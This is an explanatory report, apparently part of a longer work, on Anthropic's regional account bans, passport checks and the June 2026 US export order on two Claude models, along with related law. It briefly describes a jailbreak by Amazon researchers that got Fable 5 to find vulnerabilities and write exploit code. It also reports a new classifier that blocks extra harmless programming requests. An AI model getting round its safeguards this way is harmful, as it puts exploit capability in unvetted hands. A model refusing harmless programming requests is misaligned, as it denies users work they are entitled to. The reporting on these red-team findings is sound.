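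Unlike a passport, a New Zealand driving licence is some evidence that its holder lives in New Zealand. Two Russian citizens in Auckland with identical visas could therefore look different to Anthropic, depending on which document each photographed. Some users told EconoTimes that when Anthropic asked for a second document, they couldn't change the document type they had selected.

In June, the American magazine Wired investigated how people in China get access to Claude. Anthropic told Wired that it enforces its regional restrictions with a changing set of detection methods that includes identity verification, according to TMTPost's *Claude封号简史* (2026), a Chinese-language history of the account closures. Wired also found sellers on the messaging app Telegram offering accounts that had supposedly already passed the check.

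Anthropic hasn't explained which findings lead to a closure. A user saved the April and June versions of the help page on Diffchecker as *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. Both listed "account creation from an unsupported location" as a reason for a ban after verification, along with being under 18 and breaking the usage policy or terms. A third, later version gives only repeated violations of the usage policy or terms as examples. None of the three versions mentions nationality.

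### Hong Kong and Russia in early October

On 1 October, people in Hong Kong who had used Claude through VPNs for months began reporting that they had lost their accounts. Most had signed up through Singapore addresses, and some had used foreign payment details, according to CNews' *Россиянам приготовиться. Claude массово блокирует пользователей за использование VPN*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. One user had received an email from Anthropic's safety team about "suspicious signals" linked to his account. The number of closures was unknown. Anthropic had not announced a new policy on VPNs, but it could close these accounts without one because Hong Kong was not on its list of supported places.

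Reports from Russia are inconsistent. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, described mass closures starting on the same day, which affected even subscribers to the $200-a-month Max plan who had used the same foreign network address for more than a year. CNews found no flood of complaints from Russians when it wrote about Hong Kong, though it had reported several hundred closures in Russia in May. At least some of the people who complained in October gave their names. Roman Maresov, a manager at the Russian technology company Yandex, wrote that he would have to go back to OpenAI's programming tool Codex, according to Sobaka.ru's *Claude массово блокирует российских пользователей за использование VPN*.

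A steady foreign IP address does not necessarily hide a user's location. Some of the Russian users connected through rented servers, and an AI provider can recognise many of the addresses that belong to hosting companies. TMTPost reports that users in China also suspected that their computers' time zones, system languages and browser fonts gave them away, but they were guessing from their own experience. The Russian trade publication Sostav reports in *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* that Anthropic had tightened its checks in August and September.

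Anthropic acted consistently with its written policy when it closed the accounts of people in Hong Kong and Russia, though this was unwelcome to customers who had paid for a year. The passport cases are harder to reconcile with the policy.

### A Russian passport in New Zealand

In late October, a Russian citizen wrote on Reddit that he lived in New Zealand on a four-year visa and paid for Claude, which he used for work and personal projects. When Anthropic asked him to verify his identity, he uploaded his Russian passport. He immediately lost access without explanation, two days after paying for his subscription, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). He was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident of New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026).

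Other Russians in Georgia and Armenia described similar closures. The Russian in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic's security team said that its automated systems had detected "a large number of signals" of violations and that staff had reviewed them, but didn't identify the violations. The Insider, a Russian investigative site, described another man whose account Anthropic closed after the same check and whose appeal failed, but he appeared to be in Russia.

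One holder of a Chinese passport told EconoTimes that Anthropic had accepted the passport but later revoked access. Another passed a check on 31 October but failed a second one on 12 November, the day the updated regional policy took effect. Other Chinese passport holders passed and kept their accounts.

Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza and Tech Times UK published their reports. Users inferred from the timing that their passports had caused the closures, but the timing is weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic checks only some accounts, often because of suspicious activity, so many people asked for identification may already be close to losing access. People whose passports cause no trouble also have little reason to post about it.

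Still, a closure within moments of an upload suggests that something in the document contributed to it. The mixed results for Chinese passports make a blanket ban on them unlikely. Meduza reports that closures affected Russians abroad who had no foreign residence permit. This may be because Anthropic assumes that people live in the country that issued their passport unless it has better evidence, but the company hasn't said so.

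### Whether the policy covers him

Anthropic's written policy doesn't exclude the man in New Zealand, if his account is accurate and complete. He was in a supported country, and the ownership rule that Anthropic introduced in 2025 covers only organisations. Nothing in the published rules suggests that Anthropic means to extend it to individuals on the grounds that the Russian government controls its citizens abroad much as a parent company controls a subsidiary. That reading would also exclude Russian engineers working for companies in California.

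He might have broken the policy in a way he didn't mention or know about. He may have opened the account before leaving Russia, which the spring versions of the help page treated as grounds for a ban, or used it on a visit home. Since he used Claude for work, a Russian-controlled employer or client could have brought the account under the ownership rule. Anthropic may also have found a violation unrelated to Russia.

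A passport also gives Anthropic a verified name, which it can compare with sanctions lists. People with common names sometimes match an entry by accident. Such a match could explain one closure, but is unlikely to explain a group of closures in three countries.

Perhaps the most plausible explanation is that Anthropic's systems had already flagged the account, then counted the man's Russian passport as further evidence that he was in Russia. If so, Anthropic wrongly applied its policy to someone the policy allows. He can do little about it under Anthropic's consumer terms.

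### Bans, appeals and revenue

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its transparency page (Anthropic, 2026). It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The bans were for violations of the usage policy, the consumer and commercial terms, and the regional policy, but Anthropic doesn't say how many fell under the regional policy. The figures end before the October closures.

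The number of bans has grown quickly. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals for the first half of 2025. For the second half, it reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals, according to *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a post on the developer site DEV. The number of bans in early 2026 was almost eight times that in the second half of 2025. Some of the growth since early 2025 may come from a wider definition, because Anthropic's description of the earliest figure mentions only violations of the usage policy.

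About 11% of appeals succeeded in the first half of 2026, up from 3% in the preceding six months. The 42,000 reversals equal only 0.4% of all bans, but this isn't Anthropic's error rate, because only about one ban in 29 led to an appeal. Those who don't appeal probably include both spammers with many accounts and honest users who find it easier to switch to another chatbot.

Some successful appeals were also undeserved. In August 2024, a member of the Chinese forum LINUX DO posted an appeal template in which the user posed as an American on a business trip to China. Another member said he had used such a template to recover an old account, TMTPost reports.

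The other figure comes from the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October and amended on 2 November. Anthropic estimated that customers it had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Total revenue was $33.242 billion, so these customers paid between $1.66 billion and $2.33 billion.

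Like the number of bans, this estimate covers all kinds of violations, although Vedomosti, the Russian business daily that published it, attributed the money to buyers of unofficial access in its headline, *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026). The estimate probably includes money from AI companies that trained their own models on Claude's answers, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Sostav lists unauthorised resellers and users in unsupported countries among the violators, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how much each group paid.

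Regional violations may therefore account for much less than 5% of revenue. They could also account for more, because the estimate leaves out customers Anthropic hasn't caught. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that finding violators takes time and that their payments count as revenue until it cuts them off, Vedomosti reports. Anthropic did not predict how much of this revenue it would lose through stricter enforcement.

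### Why a small error rate can produce many wrong closures

Anthropic hasn't published an error rate for regional closures, but a hypothetical example shows how even a fairly accurate system can close many accounts by mistake. Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, and 2 million of them belong to people in unsupported regions. Its system correctly closes 90% of those, or 1.8 million. It also wrongly closes 1% of the other 98 million, or 980,000. About 35% of the 2.78 million closures are therefore mistakes.

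The share of mistaken closures depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, the proportion of legitimate accounts that the system flags:

| False-alarm rate | Correct closures | Wrong closures | Share of closures that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,800,000 | 980,000 | 35% |
| 0.5% | 1,800,000 | 490,000 | 21% |
| 0.1% | 1,800,000 | 98,000 | 5% |
| 0.01% | 1,800,000 | 9,800 | 0.5% |

Because violators are rare, even a system with a low false-alarm rate can close more accounts wrongly than correctly. If a company had 100 million accounts and 0.5% of them were in unsupported regions, a system that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would close 450,000 accounts correctly and 995,000 wrongly, so 69% of the closures would be mistakes.

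In October, Anthropic said that its system for detecting distillation had a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, according to TMTPost. That figure doesn't belong in the table because it applies to detecting certain kinds of requests, not to judging where an account holder lives. If a system wrongly flags one request in a thousand, a busy programmer could be flagged every day, so a provider would have to wait for several signals before closing an account.

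An identity check can reduce mistakes if it adds independent evidence. Suppose the provider in the example asks the 980,000 wrongly flagged users for their passports, and 50,000 of them are emigrants with passports from unsupported countries. The check clears 90% of the other 930,000 users but none of the emigrants. Wrong closures fall from 980,000 to 143,000, but the emigrants' share of them rises from 5% to 35%. The provider could avoid many of the emigrants' closures by accepting a residence permit, a local tenancy agreement or a utility bill as evidence of where someone lives.

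### Refusing service because of a passport

A provider that closed accounts because their owners were Russian citizens could break anti-discrimination law in some places. Refusing everyone who shows a Russian passport has almost the same effect, and a court might well treat the passport as a proxy for citizenship. The provider would have a better defence if it used the passport as one sign of location among several and accepted proof that the customer lived outside Russia.

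US federal law gives such a customer little protection. Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by national origin in places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres, but courts have generally not applied it to purely online services. National origin is also not the same as citizenship. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), an employment case, the Supreme Court held that refusing to hire non-citizens was not discrimination by national origin unless the rule was a cover for such discrimination.

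Another federal law, Section 1981, gives everyone "within the jurisdiction of the United States" the same right to make contracts as white citizens. Courts apply it to racial discrimination and, in some cases, to discrimination against foreigners. In *Bhandari v. First National Bank of Commerce* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the law didn't bar a private bank from refusing credit to an Indian citizen for not being American. Congress amended the law in 1991, and in *Anderson v. Conboy* (1998) another appeals court allowed a claim against a private organisation for discriminating against a non-citizen. It is less clear whether Section 1981 protects a Russian if a company refuses him but accepts French and Indian customers, and it would probably not protect someone in New Zealand.

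California's **Unruh Civil Rights Act** is a more serious risk for a company based in San Francisco. It applies to "all business establishments of every kind whatsoever", and its protected characteristics have included citizenship and immigration status since 2016. A successful claimant can get at least $4,000 per violation. In *White v. Square* (2019), the California Supreme Court allowed a lawyer to sue an online payment company over terms that excluded his kind of practice, even though he had never opened an account.

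A Russian citizen living in Los Angeles could therefore have a good claim if she could prove that Anthropic closed her account because of her citizenship. She would generally have to show intentional discrimination, not just that the checks affected Russians more often. The man in New Zealand would have a further problem, because the Unruh Act protects people "within the jurisdiction of this state", which courts have mostly read to exclude people who live and suffer the harm elsewhere.

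A company would have a strong defence if federal law required the refusal. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warned in its prospectus that export controls may require permission before people of certain nationalities get access to technology or source code, even inside the United States. But an ordinary Claude subscription includes neither the model's source code nor its weights. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order on two Claude models, which was based on nationality, was no longer in force by October.

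The man's best claim is probably under New Zealand's Human Rights Act 1993. It forbids businesses that serve the public from refusing someone because of their national origins, which under the Act include nationality and citizenship. He could complain to the Human Rights Commission, which offers free mediation, and then go to a tribunal. He would still have to show why Anthropic closed his account, and that the Act binds an American company selling to New Zealanders over the internet. New Zealand's Privacy Act could help him show the reason for the closure, because it lets people ask a business for the personal information it holds about them.

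The European Union's main equality law on goods and services covers racial and ethnic origin but expressly excludes nationality. A Frankfurt court applied a similar distinction in 2017, when an Israeli student living in Germany sued Kuwait Airways for refusing to carry him because of his passport. The court rejected his claim, partly because German equal-treatment law doesn't cover nationality.

The EU's 2018 regulation on geo-blocking may be more useful. It forbids traders to set different conditions of access to many online services because of a consumer's nationality or place of residence. It protects EU residents as well as EU citizens, so a Russian living in Berlin appears to qualify. But it was meant mainly to stop companies from treating customers in one EU country worse than those in another, so it is unclear how a court would apply it to a customer with a Russian passport.

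Nobody seems to have brought a claim against Anthropic under any of these laws over the passport closures. Meduza, The Insider and Tech Times UK report complaints on social media and appeals to the company, but no lawsuit. A claimant would first need evidence that Anthropic closed the account because of the passport, and the only explanation any of these users has published is the letter citing unspecified signals.

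## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline worldwide

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use two new Claude models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had begun checking some users' identity documents two months earlier, but it had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everybody. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the licence requirement was the US government's first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to a leading AI model.

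### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding software vulnerabilities and exploiting them to break into systems. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

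Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", with civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. The quoted wording comes from *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by News Times. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled both models that night but kept its other models running.

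Company engineers and government officials met almost daily for the next two weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

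### The government's reason and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to a Reuters report carried by iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But Lutnick didn't give Anthropic the facts behind that judgement. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said publicly that a trusted partner of Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak could produce a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

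Anthropic described something much smaller in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said that the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws the model found were minor and already known. When Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack.

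If those results are right, the jailbreak gave foreign spies nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and officials may have worried less about these flaws than about what a better jailbreak would make possible. Anthropic expected someone to eventually find a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of the model's hacking abilities.

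Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, Kessler said such assessments were the job of another Commerce Department body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His answer is a little awkward for the government, because Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

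Some observers suspected the order was retaliation. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over its refusal to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order. But the government also put pressure on OpenAI, which released its new model GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June because the government had asked it to. In its letter to Anthropic, the government had gone further and threatened penalties.

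To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests, particularly in routine programming. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also announced it would give officials computing power for testing and research, and earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards.

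Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. His department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The department set no criteria for doing so and offered no way to appeal.

### Why Anthropic couldn't comply by blocking countries

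Blocking countries would have dealt with only part of the order. If Anthropic had rejected every connection from outside the United States, it would have kept the models from most users abroad, except those with a VPN. But a German researcher in Boston is also a foreign person, and her network address would not distinguish her from an American colleague in the same office.

For export-control purposes, BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* define a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident with a green card or a protected person such as a refugee. A Russian with a green card could therefore have used Fable 5 in Los Angeles, while a Canadian on a work visa could not. An American living in Paris isn't a foreign person, but the letter also covered exports to any destination, so its wording seems to have excluded her too.

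To comply without taking the models offline for everyone, Anthropic would have needed proof of status from every user, such as a US passport, a green card or refugee papers. A driving licence would not have been enough, because foreigners can get one. Anthropic would also have had to keep checking that the person using each account was the one who had shown the document, and was still in the United States.

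Business accounts are harder to screen. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to trace every internal tool, customer service and automated agent that calls the models, as well as the employees who log in to Claude. If an American hospital builds a scheduling app on Fable 5, Anthropic receives a Filipino nurse's question with the hospital's API key and no information about her. The hospital would have to check its staff and block some of them, and Anthropic would have to trust the hospital or audit it. Cloud companies that resell Claude would have to do the same with their own customers.

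No company could have built such a system in 90 minutes. Anthropic's document checks covered only a small number of consumer accounts and were not designed to establish immigration status. During the shutdown, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, HSF Kramer reports. With those records, it might be able to obey a similar order without cutting off Americans, but it would have to hold sensitive information about many people who had done nothing suspicious.

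Lutnick's second letter largely avoided the problem by approving whole organisations, including their foreign employees. This gave Anthropic a list of customers to admit, and any provider can apply such a list.

### Items, exports and deemed exports

The EAR mainly govern items, meaning goods, software and technology. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the rules apply to items in the United States, items of American origin anywhere, and some foreign-made products that contain American content or were made using American technology. Technology means information needed to develop, produce or use a product, such as the blueprint of a jet engine. Published information, such as a library book about jet engines, is mostly exempt.

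An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence, and most ordinary goods can go to most countries without one. To find out whether a licence is needed, an exporter first looks for the item on a control list, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and then considers the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

Sending an item out of the United States is an export, whether it travels by ship or by email. BIS defines a **deemed export** as releasing technology or source code "(but not object code)" to a foreign person inside the country. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read, and object code is the version a computer runs. If a chip company in Texas shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India. If she has since become a permanent resident of Canada, it counts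 as an export to Canada instead.

The sanctions on Iran also cover services, but Lutnick's order was an export control. The question for the German researcher in Boston is therefore whether Anthropic releases a controlled item to her when Fable 5 answers her.

### What Lutnick's letter relied on

Lutnick used an **is-informed letter**, in which Commerce tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular item, use or recipient, even if the published rules don't require one. BIS sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025 about sales to China. Such letters take effect at once, without public notice or comment. Kessler told the House committee that they also don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. Lutnick technically ordered Anthropic to apply for a licence and did not ban anything, but a company has to stop while it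 waits for one.

The letter cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The main one, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers (in-country) of any item subject to the EAR" if there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela. The other, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

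Neither fits the order well. Section 744.22 covers military-intelligence users in a short list of countries, while the order also covered civilians in countries such as Norway. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce had normally used is-informed letters for dealings with particular foreign parties. The government could reply that a Chinese agency can easily get someone in Norway to open an account, so only a worldwide rule prevents diversion. That may be true, but the same reasoning would justify a worldwide ban on almost anything useful to an army.

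Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether Commerce had followed the process in Section 4817 and, if not, what authority it had to skip it. That process involves consultation between agencies and public notice before the government identifies an emerging technology for control.

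A more basic difficulty is that Section 744.22(b) lets BIS require a licence for exports and transfers of items, but doesn't let it decide that something is an export when it isn't. If Anthropic exports nothing by answering a prompt, the letter could not lawfully stop it from answering.

### Does answering a prompt export anything?

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might have been trying to control: the model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model.

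The weights are the easiest case. They are the model itself, so sending them to Toronto looks like a straightforward export of technology, and letting a foreign engineer at Anthropic open the files in San Francisco is probably a deemed export. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would not have cut off any customers. It would have shut out some of Anthropic's own researchers, perhaps including people it needed to fix the jailbreak.

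The outputs do reach the user. If Fable 5 gave someone in Shanghai the information he needed to develop a controlled hacking tool, Anthropic may have exported technology, just as a consultant would by emailing him the same advice. This seems to be the government's strongest argument, but it covers very few answers. Cooking advice, for example, isn't technology for any controlled item, and much of the information in a model's answers comes from published sources. Lutnick also named the two models themselves in his letter, and he didn't identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

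The government could still defend a complete ban by arguing that nobody can tell in advance which answers will be dangerous. Rozenshtein points out that this argument depends on whether Anthropic's safeguards work, which the two sides disputed.

That leaves access to the running model, where BIS's past advice supports Anthropic. In BIS (2009), an advisory opinion on cloud computing, the agency wrote that renting out computing capacity was not subject to the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". It added that the provider didn't have to ask about customers' nationality. In 2011 it advised that a cloud provider needs no deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data, because the provider isn't the exporter of that data.

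The closest precedent is BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). It concerned customers who used a program on the provider's servers without downloading it, much as people use Claude. BIS found that this was not an export of software, even when the users were foreign governments.

The opinions don't settle the question, however, because they cover the specific facts that particular companies asked about, as Latham & Watkins stresses. In the 2009 opinion, customers brought their own data and the provider couldn't see what they were running, whereas Anthropic supplies the model that generates the answers. In the 2014 opinion, BIS added the reservation that "there may be export of technology in this context", which leaves room for the argument about outputs.

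A rule that BIS adopted in 2016 makes the access theory harder to defend. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that, under this rule, a release has to reveal the technology, and the possibility of access isn't enough. Someone who chats with Fable 5 doesn't see its weights, design or source code.

Commerce might answer that users can still extract a model's abilities by distillation. The essay compares this with object code, which an engineer can sometimes turn back into source code with a lot of work. Giving object code to a foreigner in the United States still isn't a deemed export. The comparison isn't perfect, because someone distilling a model can use its answers directly, without reconstructing the original. But the risk of distillation would at most justify limits on customers who collect answers on a huge scale, since the German researcher's few questions a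 day aren't enough to train a rival to Claude.

The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have used the exemption for published software, but that defence looks weak. Anthropic lets the public use Fable 5 but keeps the program and weights secret, and it can't easily argue both that customers never receive the software and that the software has been published.

Congress seemed to think that BIS lacked power over remote use. In January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled items over a network. One of the bill's Senate sponsors said that BIS had no authority to require a licence when foreigners train AI models on American chips remotely. The bill is only modest evidence of what existing law means, because only one chamber has passed it. But according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts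 Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS itself had pressed for the bill, and it would hardly have needed to do so if it already had the power.

Legion, an Anthropic customer that makes software for litigators, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion had been building Fable 5 into its products, and its developers in Canada had lost access. It argued that no existing export classification covered access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the court may never rule on that point.

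Lawyers disagreed about how weak the government's position was. Rozenshtein called the legal framework at least plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay called it a considerable stretch to treat an answer as a release of the model. Under the published rules, the Harvard essay's view seems more accurate for ordinary users. Anthropic never tested that view. It had a share sale coming and its best models were offline, and it got them back in less than three weeks by negotiating.

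Kessler told the House committee that AI companies now knew that BIS had tools "to limit the dissemination of the models". He was answering a question about an executive order of 2 June, which set up a review of powerful models before release and described it as voluntary. In a letter of 3 August, five senators asked the administration whether it meant to use export controls again on foreigners inside the United States (U.S. Senate, 2026). They worried that customers would move to Chinese models if access to American ones could vanish without notice.

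### The rule on model weights that BIS never enforced

BIS had tried to control models more conventionally in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the **AI Diffusion Rule**, created a control-list entry, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced models. The entry covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, unless the developer had published the weights. The rule also set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with few limits for close allies, a near-total ban for countries under US arms embargoes such as China, and quotas for most others.

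The new entry did not apply to API access. An American company could have answered prompts from Nairobi without a licence, but might have needed one to copy the weights to a server there. The rule did restrict some cloud services. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) explains that if a cloud provider let a Chinese company train a large model on its machines, BIS would presume the finished weights were going to China, an export that needed a licence.

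On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025). The formal rescission took another eighteen months, so in June 2026 Commerce's regulations still included a control on model weights that it had promised not to use. The two provisions Lutnick cited let him act without that control, which would have been little use against Fable 5's customers anyway because they never had the weights.

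After BIS dropped the rule, Chinese companies appeared free to rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had been importing advanced chips in far larger numbers than the size of those economies would suggest, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS warned in May 2025 that supplying chips to a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies could be a sign of a forbidden military use, but it did not ban the practice outright.

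### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November, before the agency had considered public comments. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, and adds a restriction on remote computing.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in BIS's Country Group D:5, whose 22 members include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, such as ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore, whose parent is in Beijing.

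The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS adds up the computing power across data centres that share their work. Supplying more than the threshold requires a licence, and BIS will consider applications case by case.

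The rule also binds whoever runs the data centre. If the operator bought its chips for a Malaysian bank and later rents them to a Chinese AI company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. Foreign data centres run by American companies are not exempt. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters have to find out how a data centre checks its customers and their owners, and that a refusal to answer is a warning sign they have to resolve before shipping.

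A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips will be used for. American-owned recipients are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports.

BIS has a stronger legal case here than Lutnick had in June, because a chip is clearly an item and shipping it abroad is an export. WilmerHale still doubts that the statute supports the whole rule. Renting out a chip that stays in its rack doesn't transfer it in any ordinary sense, and BIS advised in 2009 that computing services were outside the EAR. BIS also maintains that an October 2023 rule already covered some of these rentals, and it has invited companies that broke that rule, many of them unknowingly, to report themselves.

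| Measure | What needed a licence | Licence needed to answer a foreigner's prompt? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Exporting advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced closed models | No | Never enforced; formally rescinded |
| Lutnick's letter, June 2026 | Any export or deemed export of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Yes, according to the government | Withdrawn |
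| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Supplying advanced chips for large-scale computing for companies from listed countries | Not for the prompt itself | In force |

### What the November rule means for a company that sells model access

The rule doesn't require Anthropic, OpenAI or anyone else to get a licence to answer prompts. It doesn't mention users' nationality or oblige providers to block private individuals in China or Russia. It leaves no general US export control written specifically for model weights, although other export rules can still apply.

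The new data-centre restriction doesn't seem to affect a provider that runs its models only in the United States. The restriction covers chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country, and the chips in a Virginia data centre stay in the United States. A provider there could sell a Chinese company any amount of model access without a licence under this rule, though sanctions, other export controls or its own policy might stop it.

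A provider that runs its models on advanced chips abroad has more to check, because the rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power. A customer who sends prompts is using the provider's chips, even though it can't choose what program they run. WilmerHale reads the rule as applying to a data centre whose customer supplies AI models to a company in a listed country. BIS's explanation of the rule mentions running advanced models as well as training them. A cautious provider would therefore assume that the rule covers heavy API use by a Chinese-owned company.

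Such a provider has to know its biggest customers' ultimate parent companies and roughly how much computing power each customer uses. That usage is hard to measure because one server may answer prompts from thousands of customers in a minute. But few customers will come near the threshold. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, renting 750 chips for a year costs about $13 million, so a Chinese-owned games studio that spends $5,000 a month on prompts is far below the threshold.

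A developer in Berlin who builds an app on someone else's model owns no chips and probably has no direct duty under the rule. But the data centre operator or the model provider may start asking about the app's customers, because the restriction also covers access through intermediaries.

The rule could affect customers like ByteDance, which uses OpenAI's models heavily through Microsoft's data centres outside China. It exempts computing for systems that only rank or recommend existing content, such as the one that chooses TikTok users' videos. A model that writes software isn't exempt, because it generates new content. If a foreign data centre was already providing ByteDance with more computing power than the threshold allows when the rule appeared, it needs a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue.

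## China's blocking of foreign models and its 2026 action against resellers

People in mainland China would have trouble opening ChatGPT even if OpenAI allowed them to use it. The Chinese government filters foreign websites and requires AI services to register before they open to the public. In 2026 the police also detained at least one person who resold access to American models.

### What the national filter blocks

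To open a website, a browser needs the numerical address that matches the site's name. It gets this address from a resolver, a server that looks up names in the domain name system (DNS). China's national filter, often called the Great Firewall, monitors these queries and returns false addresses for the sites it blocks. The browser then tries the wrong address, and the page doesn't load.

Berger and Shavitt (2024), in *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms*, used this behaviour to identify which AI sites China was blocking. In March and April 2024, they sent queries for 61 sites to more than 850,000 resolvers around the world, mostly from rented servers in Europe and North America. They counted an answer as wrong if it gave an address outside the network hosting the site, and ignored problems that lasted less than a day.

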